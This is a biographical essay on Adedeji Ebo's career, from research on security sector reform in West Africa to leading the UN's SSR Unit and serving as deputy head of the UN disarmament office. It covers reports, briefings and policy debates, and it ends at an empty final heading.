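# Adedeji Ebo's career: from security sector reform to UN disarmament

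## Education, teaching in Nigeria and research at the Geneva Centre

Adedeji Ebo is a Nigerian political scientist and United Nations official. Since October 2022 he has been Director and Deputy to the High Representative at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports states' work on disarmament. He came to disarmament from a neighbouring field. For most of his career he taught, wrote about and then managed the reform of armies, police forces and the institutions that oversee them, chiefly in West Africa. His main posts are:

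- Until 2003: associate professor and head of the Department of Political Science and Defence Studies, Nigerian Defence Academy, Kaduna
- 2003–2008: senior fellow and founding head of the Africa Programme at the Geneva Centre for the Democratic Control of Armed Forces (DCAF)
- 2008–2020: first chief of the Security Sector Reform Unit at UN headquarters, with spells in UN missions in West Africa
- March 2020–September 2022: chief of the Conventional Arms Branch, UNODA
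- Since October 2022: Director and Deputy to the High Representative, UNODA

### The terms of the field

The security sector consists of the armed forces, police, intelligence, border and prison services, the bodies that oversee them (ministries, courts, parliaments), and non-state groups that provide security, such as militias and private companies. Security sector governance is how that sector is directed, overseen and held to account. Security sector reform (SSR) means changing the sector so that it is effective and answers to civilian, democratic authority. National ownership is the principle that the country being reformed, not its donors, should make the decisions and lead the reform. Ebo mostly calls this "local ownership" in his writings.

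Ebo's *The Challenges and Opportunities of Security Sector Reform in Post-Conflict Liberia* (2005) discusses Liberia in 2003, at the end of fourteen years of civil war. The country's security sector included an army, a national police force, eight other official agencies and the rebel movements that had fought President Charles Taylor. Governance was poor because the constitution let the president alone choose the heads of the security agencies, and successive presidents used the forces to stay in power. Liberia therefore needed soldiers and police who could do their jobs, as well as a parliament, courts and a civilian-led defence ministry strong enough to restrain them. Ebo insisted on this oversight because, without it, more skilled forces may only become more efficient at brutalising people.

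### Education and the Nigerian Defence Academy

Ebo took a BA in international relations at Keele University in England, an MSc in the politics of the world economy at the London School of Economics, and a PhD in international relations at Bayero University in Nigeria, according to *Dr Adedeji Ebo*, his staff profile at King's College London, where he is a visiting professor. Neither the profile nor The Quest Times' report of his latest appointment, *UN appoints BUK alumnus as director of disarmament office*, gives the dates of his degrees or the subject of his doctoral thesis. The Quest Times report gives 2003 as the year he left the Defence Academy.

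The Academy trains officers for Nigeria's armed forces, and Ebo was also a guest lecturer at the National War College in Abuja, so many of his students were soldiers. This may explain why he later complained that most reform programmes teach parliamentarians to supervise the military, but few teach soldiers to accept it. He wanted civilian oversight included in the curricula of military academies, staff colleges and war colleges.

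Ebo was already interested in small arms. He consulted for the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, and for International Alert, a peacebuilding charity in London. In October 2003, International Alert published his overview of small arms control in West Africa.

### DCAF and the 2004 chapter

DCAF, now called the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, is an international foundation that develops norms for the security sector, recommends policy and advises countries carrying out reforms. Ebo coordinated its Africa Working Group and then headed its Africa Programme, and the work was only partly research. He went to Monrovia in mid-2004 with a joint team from DCAF and King's College London. A year later the two institutions helped run Liberia's first national dialogue on security sector reform, at which Liberians discussed what kind of security they wanted and from whom. DCAF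 also trained members of the parliament of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Ebo was thus writing about processes in which his employer was involved, though he stated in the Liberia study that the views were his own, not DCAF's.

His first long work on the region was a chapter in a DCAF yearbook, *Security Sector Reform as an Instrument of Sub-Regional Transformation in West Africa* (2004). It argues that no West African state can reform its security sector alone, because rifles, refugees and mercenaries cross borders and a neighbour's war can undo a reform programme. Ebo also objected to definitions of the security sector that include only state bodies. In Nigeria, the public often trusted vigilante groups such as the Bakassi Boys more than it trusted the police. A reform that ignores such groups has no plan to absorb them or shut them down.

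The chapter openly discusses the problems with national ownership. Armies and police forces are often part of the problem, and incumbent governments often protect them. If the government is treated as the owner, the people with most to lose from reform can end up controlling it. If donors turn instead to the opposition, the press and civil society, they can do little more than put pressure on the government. Ebo concluded that donors should encourage the conditions for ownership and not try to replace it. This is sensible, but it leaves open what a donor should do when a government refuses.

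He also observed that the closer a state is to collapse, the more room there is to rebuild its security sector properly, but the more exposed it is to an outside agenda.

### Liberia

In his 2005 study of that case, Ebo distinguished the security of the state (the safety of the government and its institutions) from the "state of security" (how far people in a society feel safe). Liberia's forces had served the first at the expense of the second ever since settlers from the United States set up home guards against the indigenous population. He then examined the peace process institution by institution, relying on UN and International Crisis Group reports, Liberian newspapers and interviews from the Monrovia visit.

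His main finding was that Liberia's transition of 2003–2005 had no national security policy and no overall plan for the security sector. In March 2004, for example, a workshop run by a defence ministry committee settled on an army of 6,500. The US military's European Command then drew up a separate design, and the target fell to 4,000 and later to 2,000, without any review of the threats the country faced.

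The job of building this army went to DynCorp, a private American company. Ebo called this the first time in West African history that a private firm had a contract to restructure a national army. That claim looks too strong, because two years later he described an earlier American contractor's "retraining and restructuring programme" in Nigeria. He objected that a contractor answers to neither the people nor the parliament of the country and that its commitment is short, which raises the question of how it would teach an army to be accountable.

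Other parts of the reform were poorly coordinated. The UN was training a new police force, but donors at the February 2004 conference pledged nothing for the courts, where magistrates earned about $20 a month. Members of the transitional parliament got their seats through a deal between the warring parties and others at the peace talks, and they worked in a building with no library and few working telephones. Planners had expected 38,000 fighters to disarm, but 103,000 did, and by Ebo's figures fewer than 14,000 of them were in reintegration programmes. Ebo's evidence that there was no overall plan is solid, because the official documents contradict one another. His evidence of continuing police brutality is thinner and comes largely from one newspaper.

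His recommendations included a broad review of security policy, a role for ECOWAS in training the army, and a body to oversee DynCorp. He suggested that the UN Peacebuilding Commission, ECOWAS, the Red Cross, the US government and DynCorp's owner, Veritas Capital, could sit on the body. The list includes no Liberian institution, which is odd in a study that ends by calling for national ownership. Perhaps Ebo thought the transitional parliament was too discredited to include, but an elected government was about to take office.

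### Donors and ownership

Ebo contributed a case study on Liberia, about outsourcing to foreign companies, to a guide for donors that the British government commissioned. The guide, *Local Ownership of Security Sector Reform* (Nathan, 2007), criticises donors for endorsing national ownership but frequently breaching it. In the same year Ebo published a journal article on donor policy, *The Role of Security Sector Reform in Sustainable Development*. Citing that article, he later wrote that donors worry about poor coordination among themselves, whereas the bigger gaps for recipient countries are in ownership and accountability.

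Sierra Leone, the subject of *The Challenges and Lessons of Security Sector Reform in Post-conflict Sierra Leone* (2006), was the more hopeful case. Organisers held workshops across the country where chiefs, religious groups, journalists and former fighters could contribute to the security review. But Sierra Leone also had strong, long-term British backing, and Ebo listed dependence on donors among its remaining problems. The example is therefore clearer evidence for consultation than for independence from donors.

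### The proposal for a common ECOWAS agenda

*Towards a Common ECOWAS Agenda on Security Sector Reform* (2007) combines these strands and expands a chapter from a yearbook published by DCAF (2007). Its argument has five steps.

It starts by contrasting donor organisations with ECOWAS. The European Union, NATO and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) are made up of donors and deliver reform to other countries, while ECOWAS is made up of recipients and its reforms concern its own members. Yet the donor organisations had developed most of the concepts that everyone used.

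The second step, which follows from this, is that outsiders drive reform in West Africa. Ebo used the term "SSR missionaries" for the aid officials, consultants and private security companies who design, run and evaluate the programmes. His Nigerian example is Military Professional Resources International, the American contractor mentioned above. It consulted the Nigerian armed forces too little, opposition grew, and the army chief who had opposed it most strongly lost his post.

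Third, Ebo argued that West African states had never held a monopoly of legitimate force, which textbook accounts of reform, following the sociologist Max Weber, assume a state has. Official forces mainly protected the government, and much of the population relied on less formal arrangements. Some armed groups fought the state, like the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, and others worked alongside it, like that country's Kamajor militia. A regional policy written only by and for governments would miss many of these groups and arrangements.

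Fourth, ECOWAS has good norms but weak practice. Its members adopted a Mechanism for conflict prevention and peacekeeping in 1999, which set up a council with powers over peace and security and allowed intervention in internal conflicts that threaten regional peace or could cause a humanitarian disaster. A Protocol on Democracy and Good Governance followed in 2001, requiring armed forces to be apolitical and under civilian authority and barring anyone from taking power except through elections. Soldiers and police still went on abusing citizens. An annex to the paper shows that five of the fifteen member states had ratified the Mechanism and eight the Protocol. Nigeria, by far the largest economy in the region, had not ratified the Mechanism. Ebo fairly cautioned that ratification is not an accurate measure of political will, so these counts may understate or overstate governments' commitment.

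Ebo ends by proposing a shared ECOWAS concept of security sector reform. Donors, who had each been free to invent their own programmes, would have to fit theirs into a common framework. The region could also take a common position on private military companies and have a voice at the UN, which was then working out its own approach to security sector reform after Slovakia held a Security Council debate on it in February 2007. Ebo saw the beginnings of such a concept in a draft ECOWAS framework for conflict prevention, and he noticed that the draft used the term security sector "governance" instead of "reform". He thought that, for recipient states, starting with "reform" draws attention to their failings and plays down what already works.

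His recommendations were modest:

- Bring civil society and the media into the negotiation of the agenda.
- Spell out what "human security", the draft's guiding idea, means in practice.
- Begin with uncontroversial confidence-building measures, such as a code of conduct for armed forces, before the harder questions.
- Harmonise security legislation across the member states.

DCAF had helped to draft the code of conduct in question, so Ebo was recommending a project in which his own institution was involved.

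He acknowledged several obstacles. Donors had more power than ECOWAS members, and the "war on terror", American interest in the Gulf of Guinea and European worries about migration would shape what donors funded. No group of reform-minded West African states was promoting the idea as Slovakia and its partners were at the UN. Security officials still thought mainly about protecting the state. English-, French- and Portuguese-speaking countries had also inherited different legal systems.

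Ebo only partly addressed a further difficulty. If governments sign good documents and then ignore them, it is unclear why another document would help. He said that a common concept was necessary but not sufficient and would need a plan for implementation, but he said little about what would make a government carry out the plan.

### What became of the proposal

Ebo had wanted West Africa to shape the global concept of security sector reform, and ECOWAS officials attended UN workshops on it in 2006. But as far as the written frameworks go, the region ended up drawing on the global concept. The UN Secretary-General set out the UN's approach in a report of May 2008, with national ownership among its principles, and the African Union adopted a continental policy in January 2013. According to Uzoechina's *Security Sector Reform and Governance Processes in West Africa* (2014), the ECOWAS framework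 was still a draft in February 2014 and took its mandate from the UN and African Union documents. ECOWAS heads of state adopted it in 2016.

The African Union policy extends ownership to regional organisations, which it treats as having a bigger stake in their members' reforms than other outside bodies. It also makes room for informal and customary security providers. Both provisions are close to what Ebo had asked for, although Uzoechina gives much of the credit for the policy to the wider African Security Sector Network. ECOWAS also adopted the code of conduct.

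The sharpest criticism comes from Uzoechina, who had worked at the ECOWAS Commission since 2008 and helped to prepare the framework. He saw in the organisation "an unspoken focus" on adopting instruments as an end in itself. Each text passes through so many levels of approval that, once leaders adopt it, people celebrate and lose sight of the next steps. Uzoechina was describing, seven years later, the weak point in Ebo's proposal. He thought the new framework could avoid this problem because it was meant to add no new norms and to prescribe steps towards obeying the existing ones, with an action plan covering tasks, timing and resources.

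Results inside the member states were disappointing too. In *Security Sector Governance in West Africa*, a DCAF study of sixteen countries, Bryden, N'Diaye and Olonisakin (2005) had already warned that democratisation does not necessarily bring democratic governance of the security sector. *Learning from West African Experiences in Security Sector Governance* (2015) judged that reform had not transformed the region's structures of power, the kind of change Ebo had called for in 2004. Its country studies, by Aning, Bangoura and colleagues, include one headed "Missed Opportunities" on Mali, one of the five states that had ratified both the Mechanism and the Protocol.

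## Running the UN's security sector reform unit

In August 2008 Ebo left DCAF to become the first chief of the Security Sector Reform Unit (SSR Unit) at UN headquarters in New York. After five years of studying reforms run by others, he now worked for an organisation that sends advisers, soldiers and police into the countries concerned.

### Why the UN created the unit

The UN had plenty of experience with police and armies but no common method. According to Security Council Report's *Security Sector Reform* (2008), the Security Council and the General Assembly asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon for recommendations in 2007. He responded with the United Nations' *Securing peace and development* (S/2008/39), dated 23 January 2008.

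When Ban presented his recommendations to the Council that May, he conceded that the UN had too often been "an ad hoc partner", according to the UN record of the speech. UN bodies shared no framework for reform work, and headquarters had few structures to guide staff in the field. The UN therefore could not reliably give good advice from peace talks through to later development work. Ban proposed a small unit at headquarters to help close these gaps.

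Ban also set out ten principles for UN support. Reform should start from a national decision, a Security Council mandate or a General Assembly resolution, and it should rest on national ownership. It needs a strategy with priorities, a timetable and named partners. A lead national body and one designated international counterpart should coordinate outside help, and someone should regularly measure progress against benchmarks. According to UN News' *Security sector reform depends on national will and capacity, UN report says* (2008), Ban warned that there are "no quick fixes" and that reform depends on the country's own will and capacity.

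The principles raise a problem that Ebo knew from Liberia. The Council can tell a mission to support reform even if the government has little interest in it, but the Council's mandate cannot create the national ownership that the principles require.

### How the unit worked

The unit belonged to the Office of Rule of Law and Security Institutions, part of the UN's peacekeeping department. It wrote policy and guidance, supported the field missions and tried to coordinate the many UN bodies that deal with security institutions. Those bodies met in an inter-agency task force, which dated from 2007 and had 14 members by 2020. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) co-chaired it.

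Peacekeeping and political missions had their own reform teams where the Security Council had mandated this support. Elsewhere, a government could invite a senior adviser, as Guinea, Burkina Faso and The Gambia did. These advisers help officials map the security sector, hold national dialogues, set up security councils and write security policies.

El Harti took the second route as an adviser to Burkina Faso's president and describes it in *Sustaining peace in West Africa*. An invited adviser gets access to the president and parliament, but the host can end the arrangement at any time, and opposition parties, unions and journalists may see the adviser as an ally of the government.

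The main products of Ebo's early years in New York were a Defence Sector Reform Policy (2011) and the Integrated Technical Guidance Notes (2012), a working manual for UN staff who support reform. The task force developed the notes. The SSR Unit, DCAF and UNDP supported the UN's launch events for them (United Nations, 2013).

### The 2010 meeting on African perspectives

The best-documented example of Ebo's work as chief is a two-day meeting in New York in May 2010. Nigeria and South Africa chaired it, the Netherlands paid for it, and the SSR Unit facilitated it. On 13 May, officials from 15 African missions to the UN met the African Union's reform adviser, Burundian army officers and Dutch embassy staff from Burundi. The next day, about 80 people from 55 national missions and 11 UN bodies attended a high-level forum at Nigeria's mission. In her opening remarks, Nigeria's ambassador, Joy Ogwu,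 explained that the meeting was held because African states had little say in the UN's reform policy, even though the vast majority of the reforms it supported were in Africa. Her remarks appear in the United Nations' *African Perspectives on Security Sector Reform* (2011).

The experts compared very different cases. South Africa had reformed its forces after apartheid mostly with its own money and with its parliament in the lead, before donors coined the term "security sector reform". Sierra Leone had relied on Britain, but its president was personally involved, and district committees brought chiefs and other civilians into security decisions. The presenter thought reform had achieved little in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Donors tied money to their own agendas, some resisted coordination, and the government was busy fighting.

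Burundi had little coordination despite its many coordinating bodies. Its National Security Council rarely met. Civil society groups had seats in the working group on security but had never attended, and most of the African countries helping with reform had no seat.

Participants disagreed about money. "You cannot own what you do not pay for", one said. Others replied that a country just out of a war may have nothing to spend, and that demanding national funding would give reluctant governments an excuse to do nothing. The co-chairs mostly sided with the first view, holding that states that claim ownership must try to pay part of the cost.

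The co-chairs were more original on capacity. Donors often justify taking charge of a reform by saying that local officials lack the capacity to lead it. The co-chairs answered that capacity consists of technical skill and knowledge of the country, and that local people are the best source of that knowledge. They also complained that international advisers stay for between three months and two years, too short a time to learn much about a place.

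Ebo presented the results to journalists on 14 May, and the United Nations' *Press Conference on African Perspectives on Security Sector Reform* (2010) summarises what he said. He said that reform would last only if it rested on national ownership, and that the countries receiving help, not the donors, should coordinate it. The UN's global approach was only as legitimate as the regional approaches that went into it, so the UN was helping the African Union to write a policy and build the capacity to carry it out. African states were giving help as well as receiving it. Angola and South Africa were helping in Congo, Egypt was helping in Burundi, and Nigeria was training officers from many countries. He added that because traditional institutions often provide more security than official ones, the UN would face a "legitimacy gap" if it found no way to work with them.

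Part of this was the co-chairs' position, and Ebo was careful not to speak for them. But much of it resembles what he had written in Geneva. The co-chairs proposed harmonising security legislation across English-, French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa, as he had recommended to ECOWAS in 2007. They also asked the African Union to regulate private companies that carry out reforms, citing the Liberian army, which he had studied in 2005, as an example. Ebo probably brought some of these ideas with him, but the evidence is circumstantial. Only the two ambassadors signed the statement, and ECOWAS's conflict prevention framework already had rules for such companies.

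The journalists also asked about harder cases such as Congo, where the government wanted the UN mission to leave and there were reports of abuses. Ebo replied that responsibility lay with the government in Kinshasa and that the UN's "elbow room is quite limited", though it did keep its staff and resources away from units identified with abuses. On Somalia, he said that security sector reform was no answer until Somalis had negotiated what kind of state they wanted. These are reasonable answers from an official who has to work within mandates. They also suggest that the UN can do little beyond withholding its help when the government responsible for reform is part of the problem.

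The meeting's clearest effect was on the African Union. Dmitry Titov, the Assistant Secretary-General in charge of Ebo's office, wrote in 2011 that many of the meeting's main findings had gone into the Union's draft policy. The final version allows for customary security providers, as the co-chairs had asked.

Its effect on the UN's own policy is harder to establish. The co-chairs wanted the Secretary-General to take account of their statement in his next report on the subject, which the Security Council requested in October 2011, with specific attention to Africa. The priorities in that report (United Nations, 2013) included inclusive national ownership and deeper partnerships, but both themes were already in the 2008 report.

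### Resolution 2151

On 28 April 2014 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2151, its first resolution devoted entirely to security sector reform. Under the resolution, each state has the sovereign right and the primary responsibility to decide its own approach and priorities. The Council also called an effective, professional and accountable security sector "the cornerstone of peace and sustainable development". Slovakia and South Africa led a Group of Friends, which built support for security sector reform among governments and grew to more than 40 states. The Council adopted a second resolution on the subject, 2553, in 2020.

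### Three postings in West Africa

Ebo left New York three times to serve as director of political affairs in a UN field office: in Mali in 2013, in Côte d'Ivoire in 2015–2016, and at the UN Office for West Africa and the Sahel in 2017–2019. *The United Nations and Security Sector Reform* (Ebo and Hänggi, 2020) lists these posts but does not describe his work in them. More is on record about the work of the last two offices.

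After the violence that followed Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, the UN mission helped the government write a national reform strategy, hold public dialogues, decentralise security and strengthen democratic oversight between 2011 and 2017. Ebo later wrote a study of this work with two colleagues, Ely Dieng and Christopher Sedgwick. They credited the mission with helping to produce the new policies and institutions but judged that lasting change would depend on politics and national reconciliation. Their caution was justified, as there were mutinies while the mission was withdrawing.

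The regional office mediates in political crises and gives political backing to the UN's reform advisers in West Africa. El Harti counted Guinea, which completed a seven-year reform with UN support, as a success, and saw positive signs in Burkina Faso and The Gambia. Soldiers then overthrew Guinea's president in September 2021 and Burkina Faso's in January 2022. Because coups have many causes, these do not prove that the UN's advice was bad. But the signs of progress El Harti listed were dialogues, new institutions and draft policies, none of which is a good measure of whether soldiers will obey civilians.

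### The 2020 book

The book that Ebo edited with Heiner Hänggi, DCAF's head of research, is about why the UN's practice has fallen so far behind its policy. UN staff and outside specialists wrote its 18 chapters in a personal capacity. Ebo wrote the conclusion and the chapter on national ownership, and co-wrote the chapters on conflict prevention, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic.

At the launch in New York on 30 January 2020, which the United Nations (2020) documented, he named four gaps:

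- The UN tells governments to coordinate their security institutions, but its own support is fragmented.
- The UN and the other organisations that support reform have not settled who does what.
- Funding falls short of what the UN's norms require, especially for oversight, national security policies and gender equality.
- Everyone endorses national ownership, but there is no common understanding of how to apply it.

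Serving officials rarely list the failings of their own field as plainly as Ebo did, and other contributors supplied details. Bernard Harborne of the World Bank said that hardly anyone checks whether a state will be able to pay its soldiers and police after the peacekeepers leave. The Bank knows how to do such reviews, but it lacks the UN's presence on the ground. Vincenza Scherrer of DCAF found that the UN had neglected the parts of its own 2011 defence policy on oversight, management and budgets. Snezana Vuksa-Coffman, Ebo's deputy, wanted a senior official to lead the inter-agency task force.

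Hänggi thought the 2008 principles were still sound and that the problem was the "disconnect" between them and the UN's operations. He wanted the General Assembly and the UN's development bodies to take up security sector reform alongside the Security Council, whose involvement had tied it too closely to countries recovering from war.

Ebo's main proposal was that states should voluntarily write national action plans for carrying out resolution 2151, with UN support. Every state could have one, so reform would no longer look like a remedy for failed states, and each country could define ownership in its own terms. However, like his plan for ECOWAS, the proposal depends on governments keeping to what they sign, and those with the worst security forces are the least likely to volunteer. Ebo had told the press in 2010 that the challenge was very often implementation rather than a lack of policy.

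### The unit's record

In April 2021, a year after Ebo moved to UNODA, the head of his old office commissioned an independent review of UN support to security sector reform in peace operations from 2014 to 2020. Waldemar Vrey, a former deputy head of the UN mission in Liberia, led a team of four. In the United Nations' *Towards Better Security Governance*, they credited the UN with building a solid set of principles. They also found that its missions had made at least partial progress in countries such as Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, for example by helping to rewrite the laws that govern the security forces. But their central conclusion was that fifteen years of impressive policy work had not shaped what missions did "in a decisive way".

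They gave several reasons. Senior mission leaders knew little about reform and often preferred to avoid it. Most of the reform staff had military backgrounds, so the work tended to focus on armies. Budgets were small, and missions learned almost nothing from one another. Some of the governments that wrote the mandates in New York then undermined them by making their own deals with host countries on counter-terrorism or migration.

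The reviewers were also sceptical about national ownership. They thought host governments and outsiders used it more as a political strategy than as a basis for carrying out reform. The principle implies that a country has one owner, but rival factions often compete for power, and the authorities may have helped cause the war. Ebo had seen much of this problem in 2004, and the UN had still not solved it.

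The team interviewed more than 130 people, but the pandemic kept it from travelling, so it heard from few officials in the host countries. Some of its members had ties to the unit. One had written for Ebo's book and another worked for DCAF, which if anything makes the team's severe criticism more convincing.

It is unclear how much of this reflects on Ebo. His biography in the book credits him with "a leading role" in developing UN policy on reform, which is plausible for the official in charge. But the task force developed the guidance notes, and governments adopted resolution 2151. Ebo was also away on field postings for at least part of each year from 2015 to 2019, which was most of the period the reviewers covered. A unit chief also does not choose mission leaders or set their budgets.

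The reviewers' criticism closest to Ebo's own work was that staff had little practical guidance on specific problems, such as what to do about armed groups that a state can neither disband nor absorb. Writing guidance was part of the unit's job, and Ebo had been raising the subject of non-state groups since his time at DCAF. But the reviewers also wanted the UN to appoint an adviser on reform at the level of Assistant Secretary-General and to put the Deputy Secretary-General in charge of the changes. They evidently thought that the main obstacles were well above Ebo's rank.

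## From conventional arms to deputy head of UN disarmament

Ebo moved to UNODA in March 2020 as chief of its Conventional Arms Branch. A UN report from May 2020 gives his old title, but UNODA's *Information Bulletin* (2020), published that June, confirms the March date. He became Director and Deputy to the High Representative on 1 October 2022. The Quest Times reported the day and month without the year, but alongside a headline about President Muhammadu Buhari's farewell visit to the UN in September 2022. By the first week of January 2023, Ebo was addressing the Security Council under the new title.

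He responded on Twitter by calling disarmament an imperative for "indivisible global peace", The Quest Times reported. He said the "real enemies" were ignorance, hunger, environmental degradation, discrimination, nativism and hate. This emphasis on threats other than weapons fits his background in security sector reform and recurs in his later interviews.

### What UNODA can and cannot do

UNODA gives treaty negotiators expert advice, tries to bridge their differences and helps governments carry out what they have agreed. It cannot disarm anyone itself; governments negotiate the treaties, choose whether to join them and decide how far to obey them. Ebo described the office's role in Claire Mom's *Between one and three million small arms in circulation in Nigeria*, an interview for the Nigerian news site TheCable from about November 2025.

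The office's work on small arms and light weapons (weapons that one person or a small crew can carry and use) shows its limits. Much of this work concerns the Programme of Action, a 2001 political agreement against the illicit trade, under which governments promise to report every two years on what they have done. When Ebo took over the branch, the next reports were due on 31 May 2020. Four days before the deadline, UNODA had received 45 reports from the UN's 193 member states, and could do little except remind the others and accept late reports. It also publishes detailed guides to small arms control, which governments don't have to follow.

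Governments' reliance on consensus also limits the office. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) examines how states have used consensus in disarmament talks since 1978. Ebo and Prizeman write that governments often treat it as the default even where the rules let them vote, because they believe it gives an agreement legitimacy and universal reach. Because disarmament directly affects national security, many states have also thought that only a decision by consensus would be credible and workable. However, one determined government can then hold up all the others. Ebo and Prizeman still expect consensus to remain central. The paper appears under their names, but UNODA published it, and its overview states that it neither approves nor disapproves of the positions states have taken.

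UNODA has five branches, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the office. One covers weapons of mass destruction, another covers conventional arms, and a third, in Geneva, serves the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum for negotiating treaties. UNODA also has a liaison office in Vienna and regional centres in Lomé for Africa, Lima for Latin America and the Caribbean, and Kathmandu for Asia and the Pacific.

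The deputy ranks between the High Representative, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the branch chiefs. *Teams*, the staff page of UNREC in Lomé, lists Ebo second, above the centre's director and the chief of the branch for regional disarmament, information and outreach. He has run the office as Officer-in-Charge, including in January 2023, when Nakamitsu was away, and in early 2026. He also briefs the Security Council and leads missions to governments and regional organisations.

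### Briefing the Security Council

Ebo's most frequent subject in 2023 was the supply of arms to Ukraine, usually at meetings that Russia had requested, and his message hardly changed. UN Press' *Preventing Diversions of Arms to Ukraine Crucial for Country, Region Security, Stability* records his warning in May 2023 that a large influx of weapons into any war creates a risk of diversion, in which weapons reach people the supplier did not intend them for. Governments could reduce the risk by assessing it before a transfer, requiring certificates that name the end user and checking on the weapons after delivery.

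On 13 October he repeated the warning and called for an immediate end to the use of landmines and cluster munitions, according to UN Press' *Speakers Tell Security Council Increased Weapons Flow to Ukraine Exacerbating Insecurity*. The briefings of 27 October and 11 December were largely similar but included new casualty figures. By the December meeting, the UN had recorded 10,058 civilian deaths in Ukraine since the invasion, according to UN Press' *Security Council Speakers Debate Arms Transfers to Ukraine*. In July 2024 Ebo told the Council that the transfers were continuing, UN News' *Security Council debates weapon transfers to Ukraine* (2024) reports.

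Ebo described Russia's invasion as a violation of the UN Charter and asked that any arms transfer, to either side, comply with international law. In the 2023 briefings, he never asked governments to stop arming Ukraine.

The second regular subject was Syria, which the Council had ordered in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons. In *Briefing to the Security Council on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2118*, Ebo (2023) reported on 5 January that 20 questions about Syria's declaration of its stocks and sites were still open. By September 2024 inspectors had found signs of undeclared activity at two sites and opened two further questions, which left 19 of 26 unresolved. Ebo called this "an extremely worrying development", according to UN Press' *Two New Outstanding Issues with Syria's Chemical Weapon Declarations 'Extremely Worrying'*. The Assad government fell that December,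 and in January 2026 Ebo welcomed the new authorities' promise of cooperation, according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

The inspectors work for a separate body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. UNODA keeps in touch with them and passes their findings to the Council, so the January 2023 briefing often uses phrases such as "I have been advised" and "it is my understanding".

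On 10 November 2025 Ebo presented the Secretary-General's report on small arms to the Security Council, which receives it every two years. In *Remarks for the Open Debate of the United Nations Security Council*, Ebo (2025) said that more than a billion firearms were in circulation. He cited breaches of arms embargoes in Libya, Yemen and Haiti and a growing trade in 3D-printed guns. Firearms had featured in 88 per cent of the documented cases of conflict-related sexual violence between 2022 and 2024. His main request was for the Council to include weapons and ammunition control in peace operation mandates and other relevant decisions. UNODA had just updated a guide to drafting such provisions.

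Ebo delivered several of these speeches explicitly on Nakamitsu's behalf, on 5 January, 27 October and 11 December 2023 and on 10 November 2025. He did so again on 10 March 2026 in a briefing on Syria, *Briefing to the Security Council on the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2118* (Ebo, 2026). Such speeches are good evidence of UNODA's position but not of his own. In the verbatim record of 27 October, *Threats to international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), he introduces a point about transparency with "As I mentioned many times before". The "I" could mean either him or Nakamitsu, since both had briefed the Council on the subject.

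The UN's summaries of the briefings of May 2023, 13 October 2023 and September 2024 do not mention Nakamitsu in this way. This is only weak evidence that Ebo was speaking for himself, because the two briefings on Ukraine make the same points as the speeches he read for her, in very similar language, and UNODA lists his October remarks with her statements.

### Nigeria and ECOWAS

Ebo's dealings with Nigeria and ECOWAS show more clearly what a deputy can get done. In 2024 Nigeria passed a law creating a National Centre for the Control of Small Arms and Light Weapons. On 12 September that year its national security adviser wrote to the UN Secretary-General asking for technical help to get the centre working. UNODA agreed and enlisted its regional centre in Lomé. Ebo told Mom that his visit to Abuja in August 2025 was a direct response to the letter. This is the easiest form of national ownership,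 because the government asked for help and its own agency was to lead.

During the visit, which UNODA (2025) dates to 5–7 August, Ebo met the national security adviser, the defence minister and the head of the police. He also went to the new centre, whose staff told him it had destroyed nearly 15,800 illicit weapons since 2024. The two sides' most useful agreement was to conduct a national baseline survey of illicit small arms, which the centre would lead with UNODA's support. International institutions would teach the method to Nigerian trainers, who would then teach others. The two sides also discussed whether Nigeria would join the African Union's 2026 Amnesty Month, when people can hand in illegal weapons without fear of arrest.

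The figures that Ebo gave Mom show why Nigeria needs a survey. Citing the African Union and the Small Arms Survey, he said that more than 40 million small arms were outside state hands in Africa, about 80 per cent of them unregistered and unmarked. He put the number in civilian possession in West Africa at nearly 11 million, and the number in circulation in Nigeria at between one and three million. Ebo stressed that the data were "indicative only", and had already warned that figures on a clandestine trade are often unreliable and out of date. The interview's headline gave the Nigerian estimate without the warning. The continental total also includes weapons held by private individuals and companies, not just those held by rebels and criminals.

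If the Nigerian range is right, the centre has destroyed between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent of the weapons in circulation. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether it is destroying weapons faster than smuggling and local manufacture add them.

The other half of the visit concerned ECOWAS, with which UNODA had a 2009 agreement on small arms. Ebo co-chaired a meeting with 22 senior ECOWAS officials, and they decided to update the agreement to cover newer problems, including armed drones and the malicious use of information technology. According to the joint communiqué, ECOWAS's *Visit of Mr. Adedeji Ebo, director and deputy to the high representative* (2025), the talks also touched on home-made bombs and autonomous weapons. UNODA offered to help revise the ECOWAS convention on small arms to address ammunition trafficking and new weapons technology.

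Ebo was particularly concerned about drones. He told Mom that their spread worries many African countries, and he urged Nigeria, one of 21 states that had called for further UN talks on armed drones, to take a larger part in the effort.

A regional approach has become harder since Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. Investigators have traced firearms used in attacks around the Gulf of Guinea to the Sahel, where those three countries lie. A new agreement with ECOWAS does not commit the three countries to anything. The UN can still work with both sides. All three took part in a workshop on gender and small arms that the Lomé centre and ECOWAS held in Abuja during Ebo's visit.

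Ebo returned a year later and met the president of the ECOWAS Commission on 19 August 2026, according to ECOWAS (2026). On 21 August the two organisations signed an addendum to the 2009 agreement, which commits them to technical assistance, training, policy work, information-sharing, joint programmes and joint fundraising. In its announcement of the signing, ECOWAS (2026) gave no budget, deadlines or named projects, and it mentioned "emerging" challenges without naming drones or any others.

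UNODA and ECOWAS have produced the addendum they promised. UNODA has also delivered some training. The Nigerian centre's arms registrar, Major General Bamidele Shafa, attended a fellowship course in Togo and Benin in October and November 2025, and helped develop a project to involve border communities in Ogun state in preventing the spread of small arms. UNODA had already helped Nigeria hold two national consultations on a plan to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. But in late 2025 the baseline survey was still only planned, and support for revising the convention had only been offered. Training and agreements may reduce the number of illegal guns, but they are not evidence that the number has fallen. Uzoechina's complaint that ECOWAS neglects what comes after a new text is a reasonable worry here too.

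### What Ebo argues in interviews

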